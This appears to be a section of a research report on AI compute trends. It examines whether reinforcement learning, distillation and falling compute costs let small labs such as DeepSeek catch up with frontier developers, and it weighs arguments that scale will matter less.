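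The gains are largest where software can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability. On three of them, which focus heavily on mathematics and programming, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

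### Whether reinforcement learning favors small labs

Scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute at first because labs started from such a low level. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Tripling post-training compute therefore raised total compute by only 2%, and Epoch AI found that doing so helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

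That advantage couldn't last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it from there would double the run's total compute. Epoch AI expected this growth to slow within little more than a year.

Compute has shifted from pretraining toward reinforcement learning, which took more than twice as much chip time as pretraining for Reflection AI's Beam. A lab also needs people and money to build and check many training environments, which are tasks with software that judges the results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

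Reinforcement learning gave small labs a chance to compete, but success at it now also depends on compute and engineering. It still favors them more than pretraining does in one respect, because it runs more easily on scattered, rented clusters.

A pretraining lead probably also makes post-training more productive. Pachocki argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. OpenAI's history shows that this can yield years of progress. Mowshowitz, on Don't Worry About the Vase, infers from the company's losses that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

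More recently, loss and capability have improved together. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 with a much lower loss than earlier models and a significantly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic may have improved its post-training at the same time, so the lower loss may not explain all of the gain in capability.

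### How fast a reached capability gets cheaper

Small labs can later match the leaders' capability with less training compute than the leaders used. Among models released from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to about 60 a year, by one estimate. The estimate is based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, the method selects the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier one, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The lower figure is the median rate, and the higher one is an average that gives more weight to the levels with better data.

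These rates are much higher than the 2.8x a year that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining alone, because they include post-training and everything that later models learned from earlier ones. Two models from Alibaba suggest that progress this fast is possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40x a year.

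The estimate has several weaknesses:

- The rate ranges from 2x to 30,000x depending on the level, so the method is very sensitive to individual models.
- Developers have had more time to train newer models for these benchmarks, and some test questions may have leaked into the training text.
- Newer models often reason at length, which moves some of the cost from training to use.
- Many closed models have no reliable compute estimate. If an efficient one is missing, a wasteful model can become the starting point for measuring later savings.

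One critic suspected that two compute-heavy models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused most of the result. Removing both left the median at 16x and lowered the weighted average only to 44x, and the critic withdrew the objection. Allowing for the other problems, a reasonable central estimate is about 20x a year, with a range of 2x to 200x. Even the critic expected a fall of about 13x over the following year.

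If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 20 each year, a lab with a hundredth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model after about 18 months. At a factor of 60 it would take 13 months, and at 2.8 about four and a half years. By then the leader will usually have a better model, so fast catch-up makes a given capability widely available without necessarily changing who is ahead.

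Going by Ivanov's formula for open-weight reasoning models, about half of the progress in the best open-weight models came from something other than a lower pretraining loss, mainly post-training. In the formula, capability rose by 6.9 points a year when the base model's loss stayed the same. That is 52% of the 13.3 points by which the best open-weight models improved, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doesn't know whether the same share applies to the closed labs.

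### Published methods, open weights and copied outputs

Several kinds of copying make catching up cheaper. When a lab publishes a method, others can skip most of the failed experiments that led to it. Even if the lab keeps the method secret, a successful product shows rivals that the goal is reachable.

A lab that downloads a pretrained model with open weights only has to pay for post-training, so its budget is a poor measure of the total compute used to make its product.

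A lab can also train its model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. The stronger model answers many questions, and the weaker one learns to predict those answers token by token. The answers show complete lines of reasoning that the weaker model might rarely find by trial and error.

In 2025, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the model brought its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to 47.0%. Training it instead on examples generated by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 brought the score to 72.6% and took less compute.

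Training on copied outputs makes a small lab look more efficient than it is, as does training on other text written by a larger model. Epoch AI notes that distillation can use a lot of compute that regulations often don't count.

A leader can slow this convergence by hiding its models' reasoning, blocking customers who collect outputs in bulk, or keeping its best models to itself so that competitors can't train on their outputs. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secret methods could substantially delay convergence, though on measures with a maximum it would still happen eventually as long as some progress is shared.

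### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known test of how far an efficient lab can get. Training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which it priced at $5.6 million. The compute and chip-hour figures are consistent, since they imply that the chips ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed. The price excludes earlier experiments and the cost of owning the cluster.

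In his January 2025 essay, Amodei judged that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. DeepSeek was closer on a narrower measure, the AIME 2024 math exam, where its R1 model scored 79.8% and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 with reinforcement learning and released it in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

OpenAI said at the time that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training text included answers written by those models. Outsiders can't tell how much those outputs helped DeepSeek.

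In July 2025, Grok 4 became the first model with a public compute estimate to pass 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Less than three months later, in September, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp also passed 65 points, with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, roughly 130 times less than Grok 4. It used only about 15% more training compute than V3, so most of its improvement over V3 probably came from post-training.

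This comparison favors DeepSeek. Many observers think xAI used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and the data exclude the leading closed models, for which nobody has good compute estimates. The comparison still shows that a lead of more than a hundredfold in training compute can disappear within months on a broad set of benchmarks if the larger lab uses its compute poorly.

DeepSeek has since trained V4 Pro with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. The earlier estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 50 times V4 Pro's compute, with a range of 18 to 93 times. GPT-4.5 took about 30 to 130 times as much compute as V3, so DeepSeek seems to have kept pace with the growth of the largest runs without clearly closing the gap.

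As of late 2026, DeepSeek looks like a strong follower. It no longer has the most efficient known recipe, because Magic reached a lower pretraining loss than V4 Pro with a sixth of the compute. Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best models by three months on average, and say the gap is often less than a year. Ivanov's trends give no reason to think the gap has since shrunk, although they exclude V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine used in that analysis.

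### The case that scale will matter less

Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that compute is becoming a worse predictor of performance. Scaling laws predict loss rather than the capabilities users care about. Better data, distillation and methods that use more compute per answer can raise performance without a larger training run. Hooker's examples include Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model with more than 20 times as many parameters.

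The example is less dramatic when measured in compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so by the 6ND rule it took only about five times less compute. Llama 3 8B also came out seven months later, so part of the difference is the usual fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, trained with the same methods, was better than the 8B model.

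Hooker's broader argument has better support. Mertens and colleagues found that models from the same developer differ greatly in efficiency, and reasoning methods brought large gains but at first required little compute. McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and 机器之心 adds that these include models that advanced the capability frontier. The best model at a given time therefore isn't always the one with the most training compute.

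Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the small lab Safe Superintelligence, predicted in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing but the supply of internet data was not. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected a return to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

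OpenAI's losses fell faster in the year after that interview than in the three years before it. This is evidence against the prediction about pretraining, and Raschka takes it as confirmation that pretraining isn't plateauing. It is weaker evidence against Sutskever's emphasis on research, since a better recipe may have caused much of the fall.

Sutskever also argued that his company has enough compute to compete. Large labs use much of theirs to serve customers, so the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in budgets. He pointed out that the first transformer experiments needed no more than 64 chips. Barnett's catalog supports his point about past discoveries, but the compute needed per innovation is rising.

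Keeping the lead after a discovery is a harder problem for this strategy. If Safe Superintelligence found a method that made training ten times as compute-efficient, it would still need enough compute to build a leading model with it before others learned how the method worked. Once a rival with 100 times the compute learned the method, it could overtake Safe Superintelligence with a single training run.
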